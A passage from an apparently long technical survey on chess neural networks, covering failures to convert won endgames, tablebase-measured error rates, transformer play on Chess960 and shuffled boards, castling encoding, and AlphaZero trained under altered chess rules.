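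With the new output, the search adds a bonus for moves that lead to positions with fewer predicted moves remaining. The bonus applies only once the expected result passes a threshold, since a preference for short games would be harmful in an undecided position. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* recommends a high threshold of 0.9 or 0.95, where 1 is a certain win, for users who experiment with extreme contempt (a setting that adjusts evaluations on the assumption that the opponent is weaker). This is probably because strong contempt raises the evaluation of positions that are not yet won, so with a low threshold the bonus would apply in them too.

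A player that takes the policy's most probable move does not use the moves-left output, so it gets no direct help from it. The release announcement describes a possible indirect benefit. If the search also uses the bonus while generating training games, the visit shares would favour quicker wins, and the policy trained on them might learn to avoid shuffling by itself. The developers presented this as a hope and gave no measurements.

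The effect on strength seems to have been small. In the TalkChess thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson wrote that the output did not appear to make Leela stronger but did tend to reduce its "trolling" in endgames. This suggests that Leela with search usually won in the end, but slowly. Some users went further and handed the game to Stockfish at a set point, according to another TalkChess thread, *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match*. Ruoss and colleagues later adopted nearly the same fix.

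### Endgames scored against perfect play

Tablebases allow an exact test in endgames with three or four pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on more than 20 million such positions, leaving out those where every move leads to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives the results for the stronger of their two networks, which had a self-play rating of 3062.

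| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Mistakes, raw policy | Mistakes, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 (0.06%) | 0 |
| Queen against nothing | 20,743 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against nothing | 24,692 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 (0.15%) | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 (0.25%) | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 (0.01%) | 0 |
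| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 (0.44%) | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 (0.14%) | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 (0.24%) | 196 |

In the four-piece endings, the raw policy made mistakes that changed the outcome in 0.23% of positions, and searching with 400 simulations cut the number of mistakes by a factor of about 67. Training also made a large difference, since a network from early in the same run, rated 1717, made mistakes in 10% of these positions without search.

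Wins were often harder to keep than draws. With a queen on each side, the raw policy made mistakes in 0.30% of won positions and 0.03% of drawn ones. Queen against rook was the main exception. Only 3.4% of the positions in that ending are draws, and the raw policy lost 2% of them. Search corrected every mistake in positions where the deciding line was short, and the few remaining mistakes were in positions that required long lines. The raw policy also made more mistakes at depths with fewer positions. Rare kinds of position may have received less training, but Haque and colleagues left counting the training positions to future work.

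Their examples show that the policy and value networks can favor different moves in the same position. In one, moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The policy gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 10.7% against 9.7%. The value network rated the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the position after the drawing move at 0.01, so a few simulations were enough to correct the choice. A search-free player choosing between these two moves with the value network would also have picked the winning one.

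In other positions the error came from the value network, and a small search made the choice of move worse. In one case the policy narrowly favoured a winning pawn move, but the value network overrated a king move that only draws. The search still chose the king move at 1,600 simulations and settled on the pawn move at about 2,700. In another, the policy and the value network both favoured a drawing king move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win.

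A network that rarely makes mistakes may still fail to finish its games. The raw policy made no mistakes with a rook against a bare king, but under this scoring a player could move its rook up and down the board for fifty moves and still have a perfect record. Haque and colleagues leave open how often the engine preserves a win while getting further from mate, and how often it would run into the fifty-move rule.

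Indecision also makes an ordinary mistake more likely, because it lengthens the game. At 0.44% per move, the mistake rate for pawn against pawn, a player who needs 50 moves has about a 20% chance of making at least one. This estimate is rough because positions drawn evenly from a tablebase differ from those that arise in games, and because mistakes may cluster.

### Draws from won positions in recent systems

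Systems from 2025 and 2026 still show the problem, though their papers give examples and indirect counts instead of a conversion rate. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes SOLIS, an engine trained on 5 million ChessBench positions with the same history-free input. Its network places positions with similar win percentages close together, and the engine favors moves that lead toward won positions. It also searches a few plies (single turns by one player) ahead.

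SOLIS has both of the ChessBench problems. In one game, it reached a winning endgame against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200 but allowed a draw by repetition, even though it was searching five plies ahead. In another, against Stockfish at equal depth, it had many winning continuations for several moves in a row but ended up moving its rook back and forth between two squares, and the game was drawn at move 87. A short search finds a mate within its range, but beyond that it compares positions that all look completely won. SOLIS treats mate in 1 and mate in 20 as equally good, so searching a few plies deeper does not by itself make it favor faster wins.

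The larger SOLIS network, searching two plies with two candidate moves, won 41 games, drew 47 and lost 12 against Stockfish limited to 1500 Elo. (The paper labels the 47 as losses, but the match points add up only if they are draws.) Drawing almost half the games against such a weak opponent while rarely losing suggests that the network often failed to finish won games, but Hamara and colleagues do not say which draws came from won positions.

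The evidence from language models is also indirect. In *ChessArena* (2025), a chess competition for language models, one model trained for chess drew 19 games, 11 by stalemate and 6 by fivefold repetition. In a stalemate, the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. This usually happens when the opponent is far ahead and careless, but the paper does not record who was winning.

Braun found a different cause in an earlier version of the self-play system. To save computation, that version left the late parts of very long games out of the main training and searched them less. The network then often failed to turn its advantages into wins before the game reached the ply limit. Each unfinished game received an unreliable label, which made the network worse at finishing later games.

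To fix this, Braun labelled cut-off games with the search's evaluation instead of a piece count. On 2,282 such positions, the search's evaluation had a Brier error (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the result) of 0.444, against 0.491 for the piece count. Braun also put fully searched endgames back into training and changed the discounting, the ply limit and the resignation rules. Conversion recovered, but the changes were made together, so their separate effects are unknown. In this case the network lacked practice with endings, which a better label for quick mates would not have corrected.

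### A missing preference

Most of this failure does not fit the definition of an outdated move. The game has not changed since training, and the slow knight check in the ChessBench example still wins, so its loss in expected result is zero. The labels never ranked the faster mate above the check, so the network learned no preference that could become outdated. Stockfish's evaluations did favor the quicker mate, but converting them to win percentages removed that difference before training.

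The move that completes a threefold repetition is an exception. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate boards and labelled each remaining one once, so a label cannot depend on how often a position has occurred in a game. A move that returns to a won position was right under the label's conditions, but it throws away the win if the position then occurs for the third time. This makes the move outdated, yet no amount of training on this input could prevent it, because the input is the same whether or not the move completes a repetition.

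The network cannot be holding on to an old preference for the slower mate, because the teacher's labels scored the fast and slow mates equally. That tie still hurts the network's results. The slow mate's 100% label is arguably outdated too, because it assumes that Stockfish will play the remaining moves, whereas in the actual game a fallible network will play them. If the network had, say, a 0.5% chance of spoiling the win on each move, a three-move mate would succeed 98.5% of the time and a thirty-move mate only 86%. The labels are therefore accurate for Stockfish but not for the network, which is a version of the mismatch that Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct in Leela.

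Missed mates can also be ordinary mistakes. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White can give checkmate at once with a queen capture on h7. Leela's BT4 network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture with check. They traced the computation inside the network and attributed the error to excessive weight on defensive considerations around White's pawn on g2. The network finds nearly every mate in one, so it plainly has not learned to be indifferent to them.

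A tablebase could show whether a search-free network fails to finish won endgames because it makes ordinary mistakes or because it has no preference for faster mates. The network would play won endgames against perfect defence, and a researcher would check after each of its moves whether the position was still won and whether mate was closer. Moves that throw away the win would be ordinary mistakes. A network that keeps the win for long stretches without getting closer to mate would lack the preference. Retraining the same network with labels that rank mates by length would test this diagnosis, because it should reduce the shuffling even if the rate of ordinary mistakes stayed the same. BT4 solves most mates in five without search, so a network can learn to find many short mates in a single forward pass, though probably far fewer mates in thirty.

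## Standard-chess networks on shuffled and impossible boards

A network trained on ordinary chess can also be given boards unlike any in its training data, while piece movement and the goal of checkmate stay the same. Any loss there is the network's own error, which can come from learned preferences that no longer fit the board or from general weakness in unfamiliar positions.

Mészáros and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this. They trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters by behavioural cloning on ChessBench, after removing the roughly 2.5 million of its 528 million boards that a game can reach only through pawn promotion. On these boards a player has more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as two queens, or has two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network reads a text description of the current board, assigns a probability to each of 1,968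 possible moves, and plays the most probable one without filtering out illegal moves.

The researchers then tested the network on eight sets of about 1,000 boards. Two of them, a set of puzzles and a set of held-out ChessBench boards, resemble the training data. The other six do not:

- The promotion puzzles contain extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, and each has a single good solution.
- The "extra pieces" and "same-coloured bishops" sets are boards of the removed kinds from real games.
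- Chess960, also called Fischer Random, shuffles the pieces on White's back rank and gives Black the mirror image. The king must stand between the rooks, and the bishops must stand on opposite colours. This allows 960 starting positions, and the test uses all of them except the standard one.
- The unrestricted shuffled starts are 1,000 back-rank arrangements sampled without those two requirements, though some may happen to meet them.
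- On the knights-and-rooks boards, White has a king, two to four rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king.

The table shows the share of boards on which the network's move was legal, and the share on which it was among Stockfish 17's top one, three, five or ten moves.

| Boards | Legal | Top choice | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
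| Ordinary test boards | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 94.2% |
| Promotion puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 37.1% | 43.1% |
| Same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 45.2% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 66.4% | 88.8% |
| Unrestricted shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 66.0% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 13.8% |

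In some rows, the top-five figure is slightly lower than the top-three figure because it excludes boards with fewer than five legal moves.

### Legal moves

The network learned the rules of movement well. At most 20 of the 1,968 moves it can choose from are legal on a starting board, so a random guess would be legal about 1% of the time, while the network's move was legal 96.5% of the time. In the promotion puzzles it made four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces (pieces that shield their own king from attack). In 342 of those puzzles a pinned piece was on the board, so the network usually coped with pins. One of the four illegal moves would have been checkmate if the queen making it had not been pinned.

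Legality probably carries over so well because it depends on only a few squares at a time. A knight moves the same way whether its owner has two knights or fifteen. Whether a knight move is good can depend on everything else on the board, and the results for move quality are much more mixed.

### How much agreement to expect

Even a network that perfectly imitated one version of Stockfish would not reach 100% agreement with another, because different versions do not always choose the same move. Mészáros and colleagues compared Stockfish 17 with the ChessBench labels, which came from the older Stockfish 16, and the moves matched on only 63 of 100 ordinary boards. The network's 56.3% agreement on the ordinary test boards is therefore not far below the most it could be expected to score.

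A random player sometimes agrees with Stockfish by luck. On a shuffled starting board, only pawns and knights can normally move, and strong players rarely open with a one-square pawn move, which leaves about 12 serious options. A player choosing among those 12 at random would pick one of Stockfish's top ten moves 83% of the time, so the network's 88.8% on Chess960 starts is only slightly better. Its top-choice rate of 22.7% is more informative, since random choice would give about 8%.

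On the knights-and-rooks boards, White has roughly 65 legal moves when it has nine knights and three rooks. A random legal move would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.5% of the time and fall in its top ten about 15% of the time. The network scored 2.0% and 13.8%, so it nearly always played legal moves but agreed with Stockfish only about as often as random choice would. These scores may understate the quality of its play, because White is overwhelmingly ahead on these boards and many moves Stockfish ranked below tenth may still have won easily.

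The same problem affects the sets with extra pieces and same-coloured bishops. The network matched Stockfish's first choice on only about 30% of these positions, although Mészáros and colleagues argue that agreement should be easier in late positions because they have fewer good moves. A player with a second queen is usually winning by a wide margin, and few people promote a pawn to a bishop unless the game is already decided. Many moves win in such positions, and the training label may be any of them, whereas Stockfish 17, the referee, favours quick mates. A fair comparison would need equally lopsided boards without the unusual pieces, which the study lacks.

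The promotion puzzles avoid this difficulty because only one move works at each step. On these puzzles, the network's agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell from 70.5% to 67.7%, and the share it solved completely fell from 58.8% to 54.7%. An extra queen or a misplaced bishop reduced the network's accuracy only slightly when the position had a clear tactical solution.

### First moves from shuffled starts

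Habits from standard chess are most likely to show in the opening moves. Mészáros and colleagues counted the first moves that the network and Stockfish chose on the 959 Chess960 boards.

| First move | Network | Stockfish 17 |
|---|---|---|
| d-pawn two squares | 360 | 150 |
| c-pawn two squares | 335 | 117 |
| e-pawn two squares | 70 | 148 |
| f-pawn two squares | 44 | 124 |
| a-, b-, g- or h-pawn two squares | 20 | 309 |
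| Any pawn one square | 22 | 85 |
| A knight | 74 | 26 |
| Not in the count (illegal) | 34 | 0 |

The network moved its c-pawn or d-pawn two squares on 72% of the boards, and Stockfish did so on 28%. Stockfish adapts to the back rank much more. It advanced the b-pawn or g-pawn two squares on 168 boards, and the network did so on 8. One likely reason is that about 420 of the 960 shuffled positions have a bishop on a1 or h1, where it can't move until the b-pawn or g-pawn, respectively, has moved. No bishop starts in a corner in standard chess. The published counts don't separate the boards by bishop placement, so this explanation is untested.

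Still, the network does respond to the arrangement of the pieces. It matched Stockfish on 22.7% of the boards, almost twice the rate of about 12% expected if it had played the same mix of moves regardless of the back rank. That expected rate is the sum, over all moves, of the network's frequency for each move multiplied by Stockfish's.

ChessBench contains the standard starting position only once, with one best move, so the preferences for moving the c-pawn and the d-pawn cannot both come directly from it. They must come largely from the many slightly later positions in which those moves were best.

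The habit may also weaken play only slightly. Near the start of a game, many first moves are close in value, and a ten-centipawn gap changes the expected result by less than one percentage point. Mészáros and colleagues counted the moves that matched Stockfish's but did not measure how much worse the others were.

The 34 boards missing from the network's count match the number of illegal moves in the first table (3.55% of 959). Every pawn can legally advance one or two squares from every shuffled start, so these illegal moves almost certainly involved a piece on the back rank. An obvious candidate is the standard opening knight move from g1 to f3, played on a board where g1 holds some other piece, but the study does not list the 34 moves.

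### Whole games against Stockfish

Mészáros and colleagues tested the network on complete games in two tournaments, one in standard chess and one in Chess960, with Stockfish at skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Each pair of players met 100 times. The network scored 61% in standard chess, placing third of six, and 36% in Chess960, placing fifth.

The network's relative Elo fell 198 points, from +88 to −110. This understates the change, because the method fixes each tournament's average rating at zero, so the other five players' average rating rose when the network's fell. The network's rating gap to each opponent is a better measure.

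| Opponent | Gap in standard chess | Gap in Chess960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | −117 | −350 | −233 |
| Stockfish level 3 | −26 | −279 | −253 |
| Stockfish level 2 | +115 | −124 | −239 |
| Stockfish level 1 | +214 | −24 | −238 |
| Stockfish level 0 | +341 | +117 | −224 |

The network's rating relative to each of the five Stockfish levels was 224 to 253 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. Each rating has an uncertainty of 26 to 31 points, so the differences among the five drops are too small to be meaningful. The gap between Stockfish's highest and lowest levels was 458 points in standard chess and 467 in Chess960, so a stretched rating scale can't explain the network's drop.

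The choice of opening positions makes the result harder to interpret. Chess960 games began only after Stockfish at full strength had played ten moves for each side. This skipped the phase when the board looks least like standard chess, so the network's first-move habits cannot have contributed to the loss. Standard games began from positions in the *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings*, which are common in the Lichess games behind ChessBench. The test therefore compares play from some of the network's most familiar positions with play from positions it had probably never seen.

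Illegal moves may also explain part of the drop. In these tournaments the network made illegal moves 0.08% of the time in standard chess and 0.64% of the time in Chess960. Over 40 moves, that gives a 3% chance of at least one illegal move in a standard game and a 23% chance in a Chess960 game. Mészáros and colleagues do not say how they handled illegal moves during play, but if an illegal move lost the game, this alone could account for about 10 of the 25 percentage points by which the network's score fell.

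### Nearly equal ratings on Lichess

On Lichess, the network's ratings were almost the same in standard bullet games (1550 ± 45), which last a minute or two per player, and in Chess960 (1571 ± 51). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people depend heavily on patterns and memorised openings, which help less when the pieces start on different squares. Stockfish, by contrast, searches in the same way in both games. If most opponents weaken along with the network, its rating against them will barely change.

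This is plausible for human opponents. But only 14% of the network's bullet games were against humans, compared with 57% of its Chess960 games, and the study does not report results against humans and bots separately. The opponents also differed in strength, with an average rating of 1572 in bullet and 2041 in Chess960.

A player rated 1571 should score about 6% against opponents rated 2041, but the network scored 30% against opponents with that average rating, with 23 wins and 14 draws in 100 games. The opponents were probably a mixture of very strong players, who nearly always won, and much weaker ones. If so, the network's rating depends on relatively few informative games. The rating placed the network above 42.9% of the site's Chess960 players, compared with 48.5% of its bullet players, so even equal ratings need not mean equal standing.

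Draws may have narrowed the gap between the two ratings. The network drew 41% of its bullet games but only 14% of its Chess960 games. Mészáros and colleagues attribute the draws to threefold repetition, which this network cannot detect. If many of those bullet draws came from won positions, its standard rating understates how well it plays before the repetitions. The matches against the same five Stockfish levels are better evidence of how much shuffling hurt this network.

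The network is also weak for a search-free policy. The largest ChessBench transformer is rated some 750 points higher against Lichess bots, so the results on odd boards may reflect this network's mediocre play more than the weaknesses of search-free policies in general.

The researchers made their claims more cautious in 2026. The first version of the paper emphasised "compositional generalization", the ability to combine learned rules in new situations. The later versions, *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* and *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, keep the finding about legal moves but describe the network's strategic reasoning as "more limited". That description fits the results better, especially on the knights-and-rooks boards.

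### Adding Chess960 to the training data

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes MAV, a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer trained on 3.1 billion standard chess positions and 1.2 billion Chess960 positions. The Chess960 positions came from all 19.8 million Chess960 games played on Lichess between August 2013 and June 2024. Stockfish 16 evaluated nearly all of the positions for one second each, and MAV learned to list moves with their values in a single pass.

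Schultz and colleagues compared MAV with the 270M ChessBench transformer, which was trained only on standard games. Every Chess960 game began from a random starting position, so the test included the opening phase that Mészáros and colleagues skipped. The table gives ratings on each tournament's internal scale.

| Player | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 15 | 1520 | 1436 |
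| ChessBench transformer, 270M | 1370 | 1208 |
| MAV, without search | 1367 | 1278 |
| Stockfish level 10 | 1225 | 1141 |

MAV and the ChessBench transformer were level in standard chess, but MAV was rated 70 points higher in Chess960. Relative to Stockfish levels 10 and 15, the closest to the transformer in strength, the transformer's rating fell 78 points from standard chess to Chess960, while MAV's fell only 5. Both networks' ratings fell further relative to much stronger or weaker Stockfish levels, though ratings are less reliable when one side wins nearly every game. The figures are reported without error margins.

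Schultz and colleagues say that MAV's advantage is "perhaps" due to its Chess960 training. Their caution is reasonable because MAV also has ten times as many parameters and trained on about six times as many standard positions. These differences gave it no advantage in standard chess, so the Chess960 positions are the most likely cause, but a larger network could still generalise better to strange boards without being stronger on familiar ones. Training the same network with and without the Chess960 positions would show whether they are the cause.

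The ChessBench transformer lost about 78 points, much less than the 224 to 253 points that the cloned network lost, although its games included the strangest part of Chess960. The two tests used different Stockfish levels, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. It probably matters that the ChessBench transformer, unlike the cloned network, can't make illegal moves and learned from a score for every legal move instead of from the best move alone.

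MAV generates its own list of legal moves. On randomly assembled boards, some of them unreachable in any real game, its chosen move was legal 99.6% of the time. Schultz and colleagues did not report the quality of its moves on these boards. Tree search with 2,000 simulations helped MAV about equally in standard chess, where it gained 340 Elo points, and in Chess960, where it gained 324.

### Castling

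Chess960 keeps every rule of standard chess except the details of castling. According to Lichess' *Chess960* page, a player still loses the right to castle with a rook once the king or that rook has moved. After castling, the king and rook end up on the same squares as in standard chess, wherever they started, which causes problems for both a network's input and its output.

The output problem comes from naming a move by its first and last squares. In standard chess, a white king going from e1 to g1 can only be castling. In Chess960, a king on f1 that castles also lands on g1, so the move looks the same as an ordinary one-square step. A king that starts on g1 does not move at all when it castles on that side. *FRC / Chess960*, a TalkChess forum post about adding the variant to an engine, explains that Stockfish avoids this confusion by writing castling as the king capturing its own rook.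 The training data of a network trained only on standard chess contains no king moves of this kind.

Leela's standard input format leaves out some information needed for Chess960. The source code of lczerolens, a Python library for studying Leela's networks, represents each castling right as a full 8-by-8 grid of ones. The grid for White's king-side right shows that White may castle on that side, but not with which rook. In standard chess it is always the rook from h1. In Chess960 both rooks can be on the same side of the king, and the input then does not show which one may still castle. More standard training could not fix this, since the information is missing from the input.

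Leela Chess Zero completed its Chess960 support in v0.25, released in 2020, which included an optional training format that can encode Chess960 castling. In the TalkChess thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, Karlson Pfannschmidt of the Leela project reported that the team had already trained a small network to test this support. One user found the network weak compared with Leela's play in standard chess, but another called the comparison unfair because the network had trained for only a day. The first user guessed that a fully trained Chess960 network would gain 100 to 150 Elo points over a standard one. The thread contains no later measurement to check that guess.

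Leela's standard networks coped fairly well with the help of search. Nay Lin Tun (2020), in *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!*, pointed out that Leela was the only undefeated engine at that stage of a Chess960 event run by the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Others in the discussion were less impressed. One wrote that older Leela networks had played more than 50 Elo points worse in Chess960, and another noted that Leela had drawn all six games with an engine it normally beats by 200 points. A Leela developer, quoted from a chat, said that the network had seen some Chess960 positions but was "still clueless" about castling, including which of the opponent's rooks could still castle.

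Mészáros and colleagues do not describe how their network handled Chess960 castling. Ten moves of play by Stockfish would have settled castling in many of the tournament games, but not all.

### Opening habits or ordinary mistakes

No study has yet counted how many errors on shuffled boards are outdated moves. A move is outdated only if it was best in the position's training counterpart, and the natural counterpart for a shuffled start is the standard starting position. All 959 boards then share one counterpart. Unless several moves tie for best there, only one first move can be outdated, so the network's c-pawn and d-pawn habits could not both qualify.

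A researcher could avoid this problem by making smaller changes, such as swapping one knight and bishop on the back rank of a common opening position. They could score every legal move with Stockfish before and after the swap, then check whether the network keeps playing the move that was best before. Boards where the swap left the best move unchanged would control for unfamiliarity alone. Such pairs are harder to build later in the game, because a shuffled game may lead to a middlegame with no obvious standard version. Other shuffled games eventually reach positions that standard chess could also produce, and mistakes there are ordinary ones rather than effects of the shuffle.

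The 34 illegal first moves would take much less work to examine, because a move that is legal from the standard start but impossible on the shuffled board would be direct evidence of a habit from standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues have released their network, code and test boards, so anyone could list those moves. Looking inside the network could also help. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) did this for human concepts such as control of the centre.

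Chess960 training seems to help, but the reason is unclear. MAV may play the variant better because its training replaced opening habits that suited the usual squares, or because it saw more kinds of position. One contributor to the 2020 Leela thread expected the benefit to appear early in the game, since later positions look much like standard chess. This could be tested by starting games from shuffled positions after zero, ten and twenty moves of Stockfish play. If the loss in strength shrinks quickly, that would suggest the unusual placement of the pieces causes it. If it stays near 230 points after twenty moves, the cause is probably something else, such as the handling of castling or illegal moves.

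## Chess without castling and other changed rules

When a rule of chess changes, the best moves change too, and no established expert play shows how. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch separately under each of nine rule changes, and once more under the standard rules. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, then studied the games. The results give an idea of what a standard network would have to relearn.

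All ten networks trained for 1 million steps on self-play games with 800 simulations per move. Each then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. To get varied games, the researchers sampled the moves for the first 20 plies from the search's visit counts. They had no other strong players of these variants to test against, so they assumed the ten networks were about equally strong.

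The table gives the results of the fast games, with piece values in pawns.

| Rules | Draws | White's score | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.2% | 51.8% | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 84.4% | 53.3% | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 90.0% | 51.0% | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawns move only one square | 88.9% | 51.6% | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
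| Stalemate wins | 86.1% | 53.0% | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Semi-torpedo: pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 81.0% | 53.6% | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo: pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 56.8% | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may step back | 91.6% | 51.1% | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may step sideways | 88.2% | 52.8% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
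| Players may capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 52.6% | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |

Most games were still draws, especially with more time per move. At one minute per move, 97.9% of standard games and 96.8% of games without castling were drawn, and Torpedo was the only variant with a draw rate below 96%. Banning castling for only the first ten moves made fast games more likely to be drawn, and Kramnik observed that AlphaZero played slower openings and castled later.

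To estimate the piece values, the researchers predicted each game's result as tanh(w · d), where d lists a constant and the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They fitted the weights w to the self-play games and divided them by the pawn's weight. The values in the standard row are close to those in chess books.

The piece values show which trades a standard network would misjudge. Giving up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn in standard chess. If pawns can step sideways, the same trade gains about 0.2 pawns, and AlphaZero often made such exchanges. Removing castling has a smaller effect. It lowers the rook's value by 0.6 pawns, perhaps because rooks take longer to leave their corners. That explanation is uncertain because the estimates have no error margins and the rook loses even more value when stalemate counts as a win, a rule that hardly affects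 the opening.

These figures are averages over whole games. More recent work includes Pav's *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (2025) and *PAWN* (2026), which estimates a piece's value in a particular position. That is closer to what a network needs to evaluate a trade.

### Openings that gained or lost

Tomašev and colleagues also started 1,000 fast games from each of four openings that strong players consider slightly dubious. The percentages below are White's score, counting a draw as half a win.

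| Opening | Standard | No castling | Torpedo | Sideways pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Defence (Black answers the d-pawn with the f-pawn) | 59% | 60% | 64% | 56% |
| Chigorin Defence (an early black knight on c6) | 59% | 67% | 68% | 86% |
| Alekhine's Defence (Black answers the e-pawn with a knight) | 59% | 71% | 70% | 71% |
| King's Gambit (White offers the f-pawn) | 41% | 45% | 41% | 33% |

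Alekhine's Defence and the Dutch Defence are equally good for Black in standard chess. Without castling, Alekhine's Defence becomes much worse while the Dutch barely changes, so a network that still ranked them as in standard chess would have no reason to avoid Alekhine's Defence. AlphaZero always played its preferred moves after the opening, so each result describes little more than one main line.

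Some of a policy's preferences disappear because they depend on a line that is no longer legal. In standard chess, AlphaZero's policy strongly favours the Berlin Defence when White starts with the e-pawn, and White's usual fourth move there is to castle. Without castling, the policy spreads its probability more widely, equivalent to about 40 times as many equally likely lines over the next 20 plies.

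A changed rule can also remove the reason for avoiding a move. When pawns can only move one square, AlphaZero as Black puts knights on a5 and c5 while White's pawn is still on b2. In standard chess this loses a piece, because the pawn jumps to b4 and attacks both knights. Under the changed rule, the pawn needs two moves to reach b4. A network trained on standard chess would probably still reject the knight move, because its training labels reflected the pawn jump without identifying it as the reason.

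### What a standard network receives

Abolishing castling differs from the other changes because standard chess already contains the resulting game: once neither side can castle, the rules are the same. Standard chess can even reach the starting position with castling rights lost. In the TalkChess thread *AlphaZero to analyse "no-castling" match* (2021), Madeleine Birchfield gives an eight-move sequence in which both players bring out their knights, move their rooks and put everything back.

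Every position in no-castling chess therefore has the same correct value as the same position in standard chess without castling rights. Any loss then comes from the network's errors, as with the missing bishop. Under Torpedo rules, however, even a perfect copy of the standard values would lead to errors.

A network's input includes castling rights, but in training these are usually missing because the kings have already castled. The network almost never receives a board with every piece on its starting square and no castling rights. After Birchfield's sequence, ChessBench's input would also have a move number of 9 and a half-move counter of 16. Simply clearing the rights at move 1 gives the network an input that no legal game can produce.

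In ordinary games, a king sometimes loses the right to castle before it has castled, but often this happens to only one side. The main example is the Berlin endgame, where Kramnik says Black's only real problem is having lost the right to castle and struggling to connect the rooks. In no-castling chess, both sides have this problem from the start, with the queens still on the board.

Kramnik's comments and the annotated games suggest several habits that could lose their justification:

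- Developing the king's knight to f3. In standard chess this helps clear the way to castle. Without castling, White may prefer to keep the f-pawn free to move to f3, so that the king can go to f2.
- Leaving the h-pawn at home. It normally shelters a castled king, but without castling its advance can give the rook a way out.
- Leaving the f-pawn at home. Kramnik thinks that opening with this pawn, a poor idea in standard chess, might become one of the better first moves, because the king can then walk to g1 by way of f2.
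- Postponing king safety. Castling takes one move, but a king that has to walk needs several, so the player must plan for them earlier.

Strong humans show some of these habits. In a blitz tournament without castling in Chennai in 2020, Arjun Kalyan, rated 2477, played his king's knight to f3 on move four against D. Gukesh. Tomašev and colleagues call the move very natural but imprecise, because AlphaZero would have kept that square for the f-pawn. Six moves later, Kalyan pushed his e-pawn when AlphaZero would have started moving the king to safety. Kramnik, who had studied the variant, answered Boris Gelfand's first move by pushing his h-pawn two squares.

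Testing a raw network for the same habits would be easy. Each no-castling position with the kings and rooks on their starting squares can be paired with the same position under the training rules, with castling rights restored. Stockfish can play both versions, so its scores would show which of the network's choices suit the old rules but not the new ones. No published study appears to have run this test on a search-free network.

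### Play without retraining

The nearest thing to such a test is a comparison of policies by Tomašev and colleagues. They sampled 20-ply openings from a variant's policy p and measured how much less likely the standard policy q made them:

D(p‖q) = average over openings s drawn from p of [log p(s) − log q(s)]

D is 0 if the two policies agree. For no-castling chess D was 13.2, which means the standard policy gave each move, on average, a little over half the probability that the no-castling policy gave it. For the variant in which stalemate wins, D was 2.5. That rule hardly matters in the opening, so 2.5 is a rough guide to how much two separately trained networks differ even when the rules have little effect. The no-castling gap is far larger, but the standard policy could still choose to castle in this comparison, and filtering out illegal moves would remove some of the gap.

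They also estimated how many extra moves a standard player would need to consider in a variant. For example, if the standard policy splits its probability equally between two moves and the variant's policy splits it equally between two others, a player combining the policies has four candidates, two more than the standard player. In general, they take the larger of the two probabilities for each move, rescale these values to add up to one, and calculate the effective number of candidates as exp(entropy). When pawns can move only one square, the variant's policy puts 60% of its probability on four modest first moves that together get only 13% from the standard policy.

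Neither measure shows what the differences cost, because two policies can favour different moves of equal value.

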